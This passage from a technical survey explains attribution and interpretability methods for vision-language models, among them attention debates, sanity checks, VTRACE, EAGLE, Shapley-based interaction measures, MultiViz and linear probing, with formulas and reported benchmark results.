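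The fixed response also makes some words easy to predict without the photograph. Once it has stated that the door stands to the right of the bed, for example, the final word "right" is easy to guess. Many other words, such as "the" and "of", depend little on the photograph anyway. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports separate results for sensitive tokens, whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is removed. For captions written by LLaVA-1.5, the paper's method beat the next best insertion score by 12.7 percent over all tokens and by 29.6 percent over the sensitive ones.

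Some researchers instead measure how well a map overlaps with the outline of the object a word refers to. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats this overlap as measuring a different property from the deletion and insertion tests. Its method raised an overlap score on captions by Qwen2-VL-2B from 39.10 to 44.45. Like agreement with where people look, better overlap doesn't establish faithfulness, because a model can name an object correctly from its surroundings.

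### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers working on text argued over whether attention weights explain a model's decision. Most of the models in the dispute had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information along.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for attention weights to explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the first, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradients. The rank correlation averaged 0.37 on film reviews, and 0.08 and 0.13 for two classes of newsgroup posts. To test the second, they shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones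 while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste", but moving it to "was" left the output the same.

Shuffling the attention weights did change the positive predictions considerably in one task, recognizing diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify the disease. The weights also correlated much more strongly with gradients, at about 0.65 on film reviews, when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network mixes information from the words before it reaches the attention layer, so that a weight on "waste" applies to a vector with information from the whole review.

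Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They removed weights by setting them to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, because otherwise the layer's output would shrink in a way that never happened in training. In their main model, they removed either the largest weight or a random one. In 84 to 90 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Often, several sentences each contained enough information to predict the class.

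Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights in ranked order until the prediction changed. This took fewer removals when they ranked the weights by gradient than when they ranked them by size. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the size ranking did. In models without such mixing, the two rankings did about equally well. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

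Later the same year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but rejecting the argument from alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without tying them to these parameters, so they had not shown that any single model would produce them. Besides, a prediction may have several valid explanations, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

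In one of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. On news articles its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960), so that task can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to predict the same labels with different attention. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task.

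However, that information is about the task, while a heat map is supposed to explain one model's decision. A word can be useful to a second network even if the first hardly used it. The correlations of Jain and Wallace and the removal experiments of Serrano and Smith are still better evidence of what a model relied on, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the correlations. Vatsa and colleagues point out that the critics studied only language tasks, and they call for a similar analysis of models that also process images. The mixing argument should be stronger for vision-language transformers, because they mix tokens in every layer instead of once.

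### Randomized weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the heat map each time. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back, stayed much the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, and people had found them convincing because edges outline objects.

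Attention rollout ignores the output layer, so it necessarily fails the first stage of this check. The 2021 relevance maps depend on gradients that pass through that layer, so changing its weights would normally change the maps. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can respond to the weights and still rank the patches badly.

### Scores with the wrong sign

Liu and colleagues tested a property that deletion and insertion largely ignore, which is whether a high score means that a token supported the answer. For each example they take the token with the largest score (ignoring its sign), remove it, and record the change in the probability of the model's answer:

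$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)$$

Here $x^*$ is the removed token. If its score is positive, removing it should lower the probability, making Δ*C* positive. If the probability rises, the explanation has the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues call this a faithfulness violation. They ran the test on VisualBERT and LXMERT with questions from VQA 2.0 and GQA. The table's middle column gives the area under the accuracy curve when they removed the highest-scoring tokens first.

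| Method | Removal test (lower is better) | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.581 | 46.8% |
| Rollout | 0.533 | 43.4% |
| Raw attention | 0.477 | 45.4% |
| LRP on the last layer only | 0.471 | 46.1% |
| LRP with gradients (2020) | 0.458 | 26.5% |
| Relevance maps (2021) | 0.451 | 21.2% |

Raw attention is nearly as good as the relevance maps on the removal test, but hardly better than random scores on the sign test. A patch with a large attention weight usually affects the answer, but in almost half of these examples the top-scoring token made the answer less likely. For example, if the model answers "right" and attends most to a mirror that shows the room reversed, the mirror may well have pushed the model towards "left".

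Gradients can show whether an input pushes the model toward or away from an answer, which attention weights can't do because they are never negative. In one comparison on VQA 2.0, raw attention had the wrong sign in 40 percent of examples, while attention multiplied by its gradient had the wrong sign in 6 percent. Using only the gradient's sign gave a rate of 27 percent, and using only its size gave 25 percent. The rate of wrong signs also rose with the number of layers in text classifiers that Liu and colleagues built to examine depth, so it may be higher in current models, whose language part is much deeper than LXMERT's.

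The test depends on a single token. When many patches show the same door, removing one changes the probability very little, and noise may determine whether it rises or falls. This could explain some of the 21 percent for the relevance maps.

### Evidence that travels through the written answer

Models that reason in writing make attribution harder, because each word they write becomes an input for the next. Yuan and colleagues found that when existing methods rank words and image patches together for such models, words take most of the top places. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but the ten tokens ranked highest by each of two recent methods included no image patches. Many were option letters, punctuation and words from the question.

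The second fault is that direct attribution can miss evidence the model used indirectly. In another example, the answer depended on an officer's cap. The model used the cap to write words such as "wearing" and "badge", then used those words to reach the answer. Direct attribution from the answer to the image ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. Following the single strongest path through the written words raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

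Their method, VTRACE, first scores the direct contribution of every token *i* to every later token *j*. In each of the *L* layers it measures how well the part that token *i* adds to token *j* lines up with the attention module's whole output at *j*, written $a_j^{\ell}$:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\max\left(0,\ \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{\ell,h}\ \tilde{v}_i^{\ell,h}\cdot a_j^{\ell}\right)}{\lVert a_j^{\ell}\rVert}$$

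The weight $\alpha_{ji}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention from token *j* to token *i* in head *h*. The vector $\tilde{v}_i^{\ell,h}$ is what the head would copy from token *i*, minus the average over all input tokens of the same modality. Subtracting the average isolates what is particular to this patch.

After dividing *W* by its largest entry to get $\hat{W}$, VTRACE adds up the paths. An entry of $\hat{W}^2$ sums all two-step paths between two tokens, an entry of $\hat{W}^3$ all three-step paths, and so on. For a sequence of *T* tokens the total is

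$$R = \hat{W} + \hat{W}^2 + \cdots + \hat{W}^{T-1} = (I - \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

The closed form on the right replaces thousands of matrix products with one inversion. To derive it, we write *S* for the identity matrix plus the sum in the middle, and multiply *S* by $I - \hat{W}$. This cancels all terms except $I - \hat{W}^T$, where the exponent *T* is the number of tokens. Every step leads to a later token, so no path can have *T* steps, and $\hat{W}^T$ is zero. *S* is therefore the inverse of $I - \hat{W}$.

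An example with invented numbers shows how the cap can rise in the ranking. The cap directly contributes 0.1 to the answer, 0.5 to "wearing" and 0.4 to "badge". "Wearing" directly contributes 0.5 to "badge" and 0.6 to the answer, and "badge" directly contributes 1.0 to the answer.

| Path from the cap to the answer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 |
| Through "wearing" | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
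| Through "badge" | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Through "wearing", then "badge" | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.25 |
| All paths | 1.05 |

A background patch with a direct contribution of 0.2 and no other path would rank above the cap if only direct contributions counted. A patch with one path that contributes 0.5 would rank above the cap if only the strongest path counted. The cap ranks above both patches when all paths count.

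The summed score doesn't measure how much information flowed. VTRACE can give less weight to longer paths, but by default it doesn't, so a token can get a high score from many long, weak paths. Averaging over layers also loses their order, so a path may combine a contribution that reached "wearing" in a late layer with one that left it in an early layer. Information can't follow such a path inside the network, although the late contribution can still affect the next word the model writes. The calculation doesn't directly include the feed-forward networks.

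To make the scores of words and patches comparable, VTRACE removes the image, the text, and then both, and measures how much less probable the response becomes. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to split the drop in probability between the image and the text. It then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that their total matches the image's share, which leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged.

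Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The table gives some of their results for MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen so that answering them requires the image. FlashTrace, one of the two methods in the example with the dogs, follows attribution back through the written reasoning for a limited number of steps.

| Method | Insertion, image only (higher is better) | Deletion, image only (lower is better) | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
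|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

VTRACE also came first on the other five sets of questions. The older methods ranked less consistently. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, rollout had a better insertion score than AttnLRP (0.627 against 0.612) but a worse deletion score (0.444 against 0.419), so a single test can't establish which of two methods is more faithful. The 2021 relevance maps and GLIMPSE, both designed for models that process images, were not among the seven competitors.

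Most of the advantage comes from the sum over paths. Removing it lowered the average insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the adjustment between modalities lowered it only to 0.602. The adjustment and the test both use the loss of probability after removing tokens, so some gain from the adjustment was to be expected. VTRACE did about as well when the model's answer was wrong (0.636 on images alone) as when it was right (0.644), which matters because people most often want an explanation for a mistake.

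### Searching for the regions that matter

If removing parts of the image is the test of a heat map, a researcher can also build the map that way from the start. Chen and colleagues do this with a method called EAGLE. Despite the word "attend" in their title, it doesn't read attention weights or gradients and needs only the model's output probabilities. It divides the image into 64 regions that follow visible edges, and looks for a small set *S* of regions with a high value of

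$$F(S) = p(y \mid S) + \bigl(1 - p(y \mid V \setminus S)\bigr)$$

where *y* is the word to be explained and *V* the set of all regions. The first term is high if the regions in *S* are sufficient for the word when the model sees nothing else. The second is high if they are necessary, so that the word becomes improbable without them. For a longer answer, EAGLE adds up these values over the chosen words.

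Trying every possible set would take too long, so EAGLE adds one region at a time, always the one that raises *F* most, until it has ranked all 64. This requires scoring 2,080 sets. For captions by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE took 436 seconds per explanation, compared with 22 for LLaVA-CAM, a gradient method. EAGLE needed less memory (18 gigabytes against 47) because it stores no gradients. It scored 0.701 on insertion and 0.460 on deletion, against 0.561 and 0.546 for LLaVA-CAM. On questions from MMVP, which tests fine visual details, EAGLE's lead in insertion was much smaller (0.782 against 0.751). Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers that depend more on reasoning and habits of language than on the picture.

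The ranking also helps to identify which words depend on the image. EAGLE restores the regions in order and adds up how far each word's probability lies above its lowest value. The probability of a word such as "of" stays level, while that of "banana" rises when the fruit appears. Comparing only the full image with no image would be less reliable, because a word's probability can rise as the first regions return and then fall as others follow.

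EAGLE leads in the two tests partly because its search optimizes what they measure. The first term of *F* is what an insertion test measures, and the second is what a deletion test measures. When Chen and colleagues dropped the second term, the insertion score stayed almost the same (0.698) but the deletion score worsened to 0.525. When they dropped the first, deletion stayed at 0.461 and insertion fell to 0.618. If blurring or blanking regions itself disrupts the model's output, the search will favor regions that produce this effect, and the test scores will improve as a result.

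Correcting a model's mistakes provides another kind of evidence. Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly from RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and looked for regions whose removal reversed the answer. In one picture, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly under a fork, but recognized it after they removed the head of the fork. In another, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard, and the region they found was a surfboard.

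Adding one region at a time can miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore search for a whole set of fixed size. They sample many sets at random, keep the best, and make the regions in those sets more likely to be sampled in the next round. On RePOPE, a single set found this way corrected 94.44 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's wrong answers and 96.00 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. These rates are better evidence that the method can correct errors than that it explains them, because with only two possible answers, any change to the picture that reverses a wrong answer corrects it, even if the change only makes the object harder to see. Hiding random regions of the same total size would show how many answers change regardless of which regions are hidden.

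## Can these methods show how image and text work together?

A heat map for the question about the door may highlight both the door in the photograph and the word "door" in the question, whether or not the model matched the word to the object. Each score on the map describes one token, so two high scores don't show whether the effect of either token depended on the other. A model that scored the photograph and the question separately and then added the results could produce the same map.

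### Interaction and Shapley values

Measuring an interaction takes four runs of the model. Let *u* be the patches that show the door, *v* the word "door", and *f* the score of the answer "right". The researcher records the score with both, with only the patches, with only the word and with neither, and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. The interaction is

$$I(u,v) = f(u,v) - f(u) - f(v) + f(\text{neither})$$

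If the four scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. Separately, the patches and the word add a total of 0.3 to the score, and the other 0.6 appears only when the model has both. If either one alone brought the score to 0.9 and adding the other didn't change it, the interaction would be −0.9, a sign of redundancy. If the patches alone gave 0.5, the word alone 0.4 and both together 0.9, the interaction would be zero.

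Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. With two players, each receives the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The patches add 0.2 to an empty input and 0.8 to an input that already has the word, so their share is 0.5. The word adds 0.1 to an empty input and 0.7 to an input that already has the patches, so its share is 0.4. The shares add up to 0.9, and each includes half of the interaction. The additive model with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has the same Shapley values, so heat maps of these values would be identical for the two models.

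Yuan and colleagues' VTRACE method uses this split to put image and text scores on one scale. It treats the whole image as one player and the whole prompt as the other. With the numbers above, the image would receive 0.5 of the 0.9 total, or 56 percent. The split doesn't show how much of the total came from the interaction.

With *N* tokens, the Shapley value of token *i* averages what it adds to every possible set *S* of other tokens:

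$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\,\not\ni\,i}\binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of tokens other than *i* that are the same size as *S*. Together with the factor 1/*N*, it weights each set by the probability that exactly its tokens come before *i* in a random order. Fifty tokens have more than 10¹⁵ subsets, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample of them.

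An interaction also depends on the scale of *f*. For example, a yes-or-no model might have a logit (the raw score it converts into a probability) of −4 with neither input, −2 with either one alone and 0 with both. The logits are additive, so their interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and their interaction is 0.28.

### Comparing a model with its additive approximation

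Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, asked how well a model would do if it could only add a text score and an image score. Their method, EMAP, doesn't remove any tokens. It pairs each of the *N* texts in a test set with each of the *N* images, mismatched pairs included, and runs the model on all of them. For text $t_i$ and its own image $v_i$, the additive prediction is

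$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \hat\mu$$

The first term is the text's average score over all images, the second is the image's average score over all texts, and $\hat\mu$ is the average over all pairs. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive function fits the model's outputs on these pairs with lower squared error.

Their worked example has three texts and three images, and *f* is the logit for "yes".

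| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average for the image | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For text 2 with its own image, the additive prediction is 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.60 = 2.1, while the model's score is 3.0. The difference of 0.9 is the interaction, measured against the average of other pairs instead of an empty input. For the other two matched pairs, the additive predictions are −0.8 and 0.5, while the model's scores are −1.3 and 0.7. All three predictions have the same sign as the model's scores, so the yes-or-no answers stay the same. EMAP can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even when a model's scores contain interactions.

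Hessel and Lee used EMAP to remove the interactions between image and text from LXMERT's predictions on two sets of questions designed to require both modalities. Accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4 and 18.1 percent, respectively. So LXMERT used interactions, although its remaining, additive part did about as well as older models that read only the question.

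The results were different on seven tasks built from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit posts, whose data had not been balanced in this way. On six of them, EMAP barely lowered the best model's score. In one of these, judging the sentiment of tweets, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9 percent and a purely additive one 76.1 percent. The EMAP version of the better model still scored 80.7 percent, so almost all of its advantage came from better separate processing of text and image. The exception was classifying how a tweet's text and image relate, where the F1 score fell from 53.4 to 51.0. Hessel and Lee caution that such results describe particular models on particular data. An interaction that no current model uses may still be necessary for understanding the posts.

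EMAP produces a number for a dataset. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to single examples. It splits the model's logit for an answer into the additive part and the remaining interaction part, then applies LIME to each. LIME, an older method, hides parts of an input at random and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. This gives four sets of scores: the image's own contribution, the text's own contribution, the image's part in the interaction, and the text's part in the interaction.

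When LXMERT answered "glass" to a question about what a table was made of, ordinary LIME highlighted parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's map of the image's own contribution highlighted the bottle, a wine glass and the table, which all suggest "glass" regardless of the question. Its map of the interaction between image and text highlighted only the table.

Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on artificial data, where they knew which part of the answer came from an interaction and which did not. DIME's scores for the two parts correlated at 0.95 or higher with the correct ones, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LIME. On LXMERT, replacing the question with another about the same picture hardly changed the image's own map (an average cosine distance of 0.001) but greatly changed the interaction map (0.808). The first result is weak evidence, because the image's own map is by design an average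 over many questions. In a small study, five annotators judged whether 52 LXMERT answers came mainly from the text, the image or their interaction. With DIME, their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but nobody knew the right classifications, so they may have agreed on wrong ones.

DIME also revealed cases where the text's own contribution outweighed a correct image-text interaction. In one case, the interaction map showed that LXMERT had located the baseball bat the question was about, but the text's contribution led it to answer "glove".

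### Reliance on text or image

How much a model relies on each modality is a separate question, and research on models from 2019 to 2021 gave conflicting answers. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) removed one modality and measured how well the model could predict hidden parts of the other. They tested LXMERT, ViLBERT, VisualBERT, UNITER and VL-BERT after training all five on the same captioned images.

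In a pair of tests, models used the image to predict words much more than they used words to predict objects. In the first test, the model had to fill in a hidden phrase in a caption, such as "girl", with the full image, without the region that showed the girl, or without any image. Removing the whole image raised the prediction error by up to 25 percent. In the second test, the model had to name the type of object in a hidden region. Removing the whole caption raised the error by only 1 to 10 percent, and removing just the phrase that named the object raised it by 0.5 to 3 percent.

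Frank and colleagues then looked for the cause. Changing the training objective, the starting weights or the masking of overlapping regions made no clear difference. They came to suspect the training labels, which an object detector had produced. The detector's top label matched the noun in the human caption in only 38 percent of the examples where the two could be compared. Using the caption therefore does little to help a model predict these labels, even when the caption names the object.

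Removing a modality measures its own contribution and its interaction with the other modality together. In the example, the score is 0.9 with both image patches and text, 0.2 with only the patches, 0.1 with only the text, and 0 with neither. Hiding the patches therefore lowers the score by 0.8, of which 0.2 is what the patches contribute alone and 0.6 is the interaction.

Other measurements suggested that models relied more on text. VALUE, an early set of probing tasks, found that text received more attention than images. The Perceptual Score measures how much accuracy falls when the image or text is replaced with a random one. LXMERT scored 32.5 for images and 41.6 for text. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) argued that methods based on accuracy miss some uses of a modality. If a model uses the image but still answers wrongly, removing the image can't lower its accuracy on that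 example. A model that correctly judges that a caption and an image don't match will probably give the same answer when the image is blank.

MM-SHAP therefore uses the output instead of its correctness. It estimates a Shapley value for every word and patch, ignores the signs, and computes the text's share of the total:

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j| + \sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

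Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. CLIP encodes image and text separately and compares the results, while ALBEF adds cross-modal layers to separate encoders. The table gives the text's share in percent. The VALSE figures are for correct captions, which the dataset pairs with versions in which a word or phrase is wrong.

| Task | LXMERT | CLIP | ALBEF trained for question answering |
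|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images with their own captions | 35.5 | 50.3 | 64.1 |
| Matching images with random captions | 62.8 | 52.9 | 62.8 |
| Matching on VALSE | 41.9 | 50.7 | 62.4 |
| Questions from VQA 2.0 | 51.5 | not tested | 66.7 |
| Questions from GQA | 57.8 | not tested | not tested |

LXMERT relied more on the image when a caption fitted the picture and more on the caption when it didn't. ALBEF relied more on text in every version, and CLIP was nearly balanced, so such models do not all favour the same modality. Parcalabescu and Frank sided with Frank and colleagues on LXMERT, citing its score of 41.9 percent on VALSE. However, the Perceptual Score result came from question answering, where text's share was slightly more than half by their own measure, so the two results conflict less than Parcalabescu and Frank suggest.

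A balanced share is weak evidence of whether image and text interact. Text would receive 44 percent in both the interactive and additive examples, because their Shapley values are the same. Ignoring the signs of these values also hides whether a token pushed the model towards or away from its answer.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, kept the signs and measured reliance on text in nine more recent models, including versions of Qwen3-VL. They first record the probabilities $p_{\text{LM}}$ that a model gives the possible answers when it has only the text. A model asked about the colour of bananas might favour "yellow", for example. For a set *S* of words and patches, they then calculate how much closer these tokens bring the model to its text-only answer:

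$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{LM}}\,\|\,p_{\emptyset}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{LM}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. $p_S$ gives the model's answer probabilities with only the tokens in *S*, and $p_{\emptyset}$ gives them with no tokens. The Shapley values of *v* are positive for tokens that move the model towards the text-only answer and negative for tokens that move it away. The final score, language prior bias (LPB), is the average Shapley value of the words, reduced when the patches move the model in the opposite direction.

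On VLind-Bench-LP, a test of this bias, accuracy was 96 percent for the tenth of examples with the lowest LPB and 15 percent for the tenth with the highest. Recent models therefore still ignore pictures in some cases. Part of this relationship is built into the test, because when a picture shows bananas that aren't yellow, an answer close to the text-only one is wrong. The score is less informative when text and picture agree. If a model uses the picture to identify a yellow banana, the score doesn't reflect that, because the patches don't move the answer away from "yellow". Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also used the scores to revise prompts, which corrected 30.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 1.9 percent for adding a fixed neutral phrase.

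### MultiViz

Shapley values and EMAP need many runs of the model. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MULTIVIZ*, proposed a cheaper test for interactions based on gradients, as part of a larger visualization tool. A second-order gradient measures how the effect of one input changes when another input changes. Suppose the score is

$$f(u,v) = 0.2u + 0.1v + 0.6uv$$

where *u* and *v* are 1 if the model has the patches or the word and 0 if it doesn't. This gives the same four scores as before. Differentiating with respect to *u* leaves 0.2 + 0.6*v*, and differentiating that with respect to *v* leaves 0.6, the interaction. The separate contributions disappear. In a real network the second-order gradient varies from point to point, so it describes only small changes around the actual input and may miss what happens when a word or patch disappears completely.

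To use it, a person picks a word, and the tool highlights the parts of the image whose second-order gradients with that word are largest. For "birds", it highlighted all the birds in a photograph. This is one of MultiViz's four stages:

- It scores the words and image parts separately, with established methods such as gradients, LIME or Shapley values.
- It displays interactions between modalities, with second-order gradients, EMAP or DIME.
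- It examines single features (numbers in the vector just before the output) by showing what activates them in the current example and which other examples activate them most.
- It fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to these features, to show which of them lead to the prediction.

In the main user study, people tried to guess a model's output from the visualizations, with three people in each group and 20 examples per person. For LXMERT on VQA 2.0, people guessed 55.0 percent correctly with only the separate scores, 65.0 percent with the interaction displays added, and 81.7 percent with all four stages. For a model that assigned genres to films, adding interaction displays raised accuracy only from 50.0 to 53.7 percent. With three people per group, differences of this size are uncertain. Every group had some visualization, so the study doesn't show how well people would have guessed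 from the picture and question alone.

Other participants named the concepts behind features and sorted model errors by stage. They were more confident and agreed with each other more often when they had the full displays. Liang and colleagues note that confidence and agreement are substitutes for accuracy, since no correct labels exist.

A debugging case provides firmer evidence. Three users examined five features that were highly active when LXMERT made mistakes, and found that two of them concerned colour. The model was right on only 5.5 percent of the examples where either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue". Liang and colleagues then searched the code and found that a widely used version of LXMERT swapped the red and blue channels of every image. MultiViz had correctly identified colour as the problem but misplaced the fault. Its displays indicated that the model perceived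 the image correctly and failed at prediction, but the channels had been swapped before the model received the image.

### Scores for pairs of words and patches

Computing interaction scores for every word and patch would require an enormous number of runs. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by building a model that sorts its evidence by type. The method, Feature-level I²MoE, keeps existing pretrained image and text encoders unchanged and trains a new fusion layer on top of them, with four small networks called experts. Two handle evidence unique to the image or to the text, one handles redundant evidence that either modality could supply, and one handles synergistic evidence that requires both. Another network sets the weight of each expert's prediction, and part of the training objective encourages the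 experts to specialize.

To explain a prediction, Kim and colleagues first score single words and patches for each expert with attention rollout weighted by gradients, and keep only the highest. They then score pairs of the remaining words and patches. For the synergy expert they use the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction of *u* and *v* over all sets *S* of other tokens that might be present:

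$$\text{SII}(u,v) = \sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{u,v\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{(|F|-1)!}\,\Delta_{uv}(S)$$

$$\Delta_{uv}(S) = f(S\cup\{u,v\}) - f(S\cup\{u\}) - f(S\cup\{v\}) + f(S)$$

*F* is the set of candidate tokens. These are the standard weights, which add up to 1. In the running example with only two tokens, *S* is empty and the index is 0.6. If a third token removed the interaction whenever it was present, the index would be 0.3. Kim and colleagues print a denominator of 2|*F*|! instead, which divides every value by 2|*F*| but doesn't change the ranking of pairs within the same set *F*. They estimate the index from a random sample of sets.

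The redundancy expert's score compares the gain from both tokens with the larger of the two single gains. It is high if one token alone raises the output a lot and adding the other makes little difference. Two substitutes score 0.9 if either token alone gives a gain of 0.9 and so do both together. A pair in which one token gives 0.9 and the other is irrelevant also scores 0.9, so the score can't distinguish a redundant token from an irrelevant one. The simple interaction does separate these cases, because it is −0.9 for the substitutes and zero for the other pair.

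Kim and colleagues tested the rankings by masking pairs of tokens. They formed all cross-modal pairs from the top 10 percent of tokens in each modality, then masked either the highest-scoring 5 percent of pairs or the same number of random pairs. The task in MM-IMDb is to predict a film's genre from its poster and plot summary, and the task in MMHS150K is to decide whether a tweet with an image is hate speech. In ENRICO, the task is to identify the type of an app screen from a screenshot and a wireframe drawing, so both inputs are images. The table gives micro-F1 for MM-IMDb and accuracy for the others, in percent.

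| | MM-IMDb | ENRICO | MMHS150K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 67.89 | 54.79 | 70.04 |
| Synergy expert, random pairs | 57.03 | 51.37 | 67.96 |
| Synergy expert, top pairs | 56.00 | 47.95 | 67.98 |
| Redundancy expert, random pairs | 61.36 | 52.40 | 68.39 |
| Redundancy expert, top pairs | 59.32 | 51.71 | 67.45 |

Masking the top pairs reduced performance more in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, synergy on MMHS150K, there was almost no difference, although Kim and colleagues describe the larger drops as consistent. The gaps are mostly small, and each dataset's results come from a single trained model.

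The test also doesn't separate interaction from importance. Masking a word and a patch removes what each contributes alone as well as what they contribute together, and some tokens in the top 10 percent matter more than others. Even in an additive model, where tokens don't interact, masking two important tokens would do more harm than masking two less important ones. Also masking each token separately, and comparing the sum of those two losses with the loss from masking both, would isolate the interaction.

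Feature-level I²MoE explains only the fusion layer that it trains. Applying it to VisualBERT or Qwen3-VL would mean replacing the layers that combine image and text. The word-patch pairs it found would then explain the new model's answer about the door, not the original model's.

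## What is a probing task, and what have probes found?

A heat map explains one answer, while a probing task tests what a component of the model encodes across many examples.

### The basic recipe

A researcher collects many photographs with a door and a bed and labels each one "left" or "right". The model processes every photograph together with a question. Its weights stay frozen, which means that nothing in the experiment changes them. For each example the researcher saves the vector *h* at a chosen token and layer, such as the word "door" after layer 8, then trains a classifier, the probe, to turn this vector into a probability for each label:

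$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix *W* has one row per label, and *b* has one number per label. With 768 numbers in *h* and two labels, the probe has 1,538 parameters. Training adjusts only these, to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out examples. These should come from photographs not used in training, because otherwise the probe could succeed by memorizing pictures.

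Repeating the procedure at every layer shows how accuracy changes through the model. If accuracy were 55 percent after layer 2, 80 percent after layer 8 and 78 percent after layer 12, the door's position would become easier to decode somewhere between layers 2 and 8. This probe is linear, so it succeeds only if a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* separates the labels. A small neural network used as a probe can find more complicated patterns, but it can also learn more of the task by itself.

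A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If the door is on the right in 70 percent of the photographs, a probe that always outputs "right" scores 70 percent. A stricter baseline is the same probe's score on a copy of the model with random weights, which shows how much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the model's training. Probing the image encoder's features shows what information was available before the model combined image and text. Pairing each photograph with the wrong text helps show how much of the score came from the words.

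### Three uses of the word "probing"

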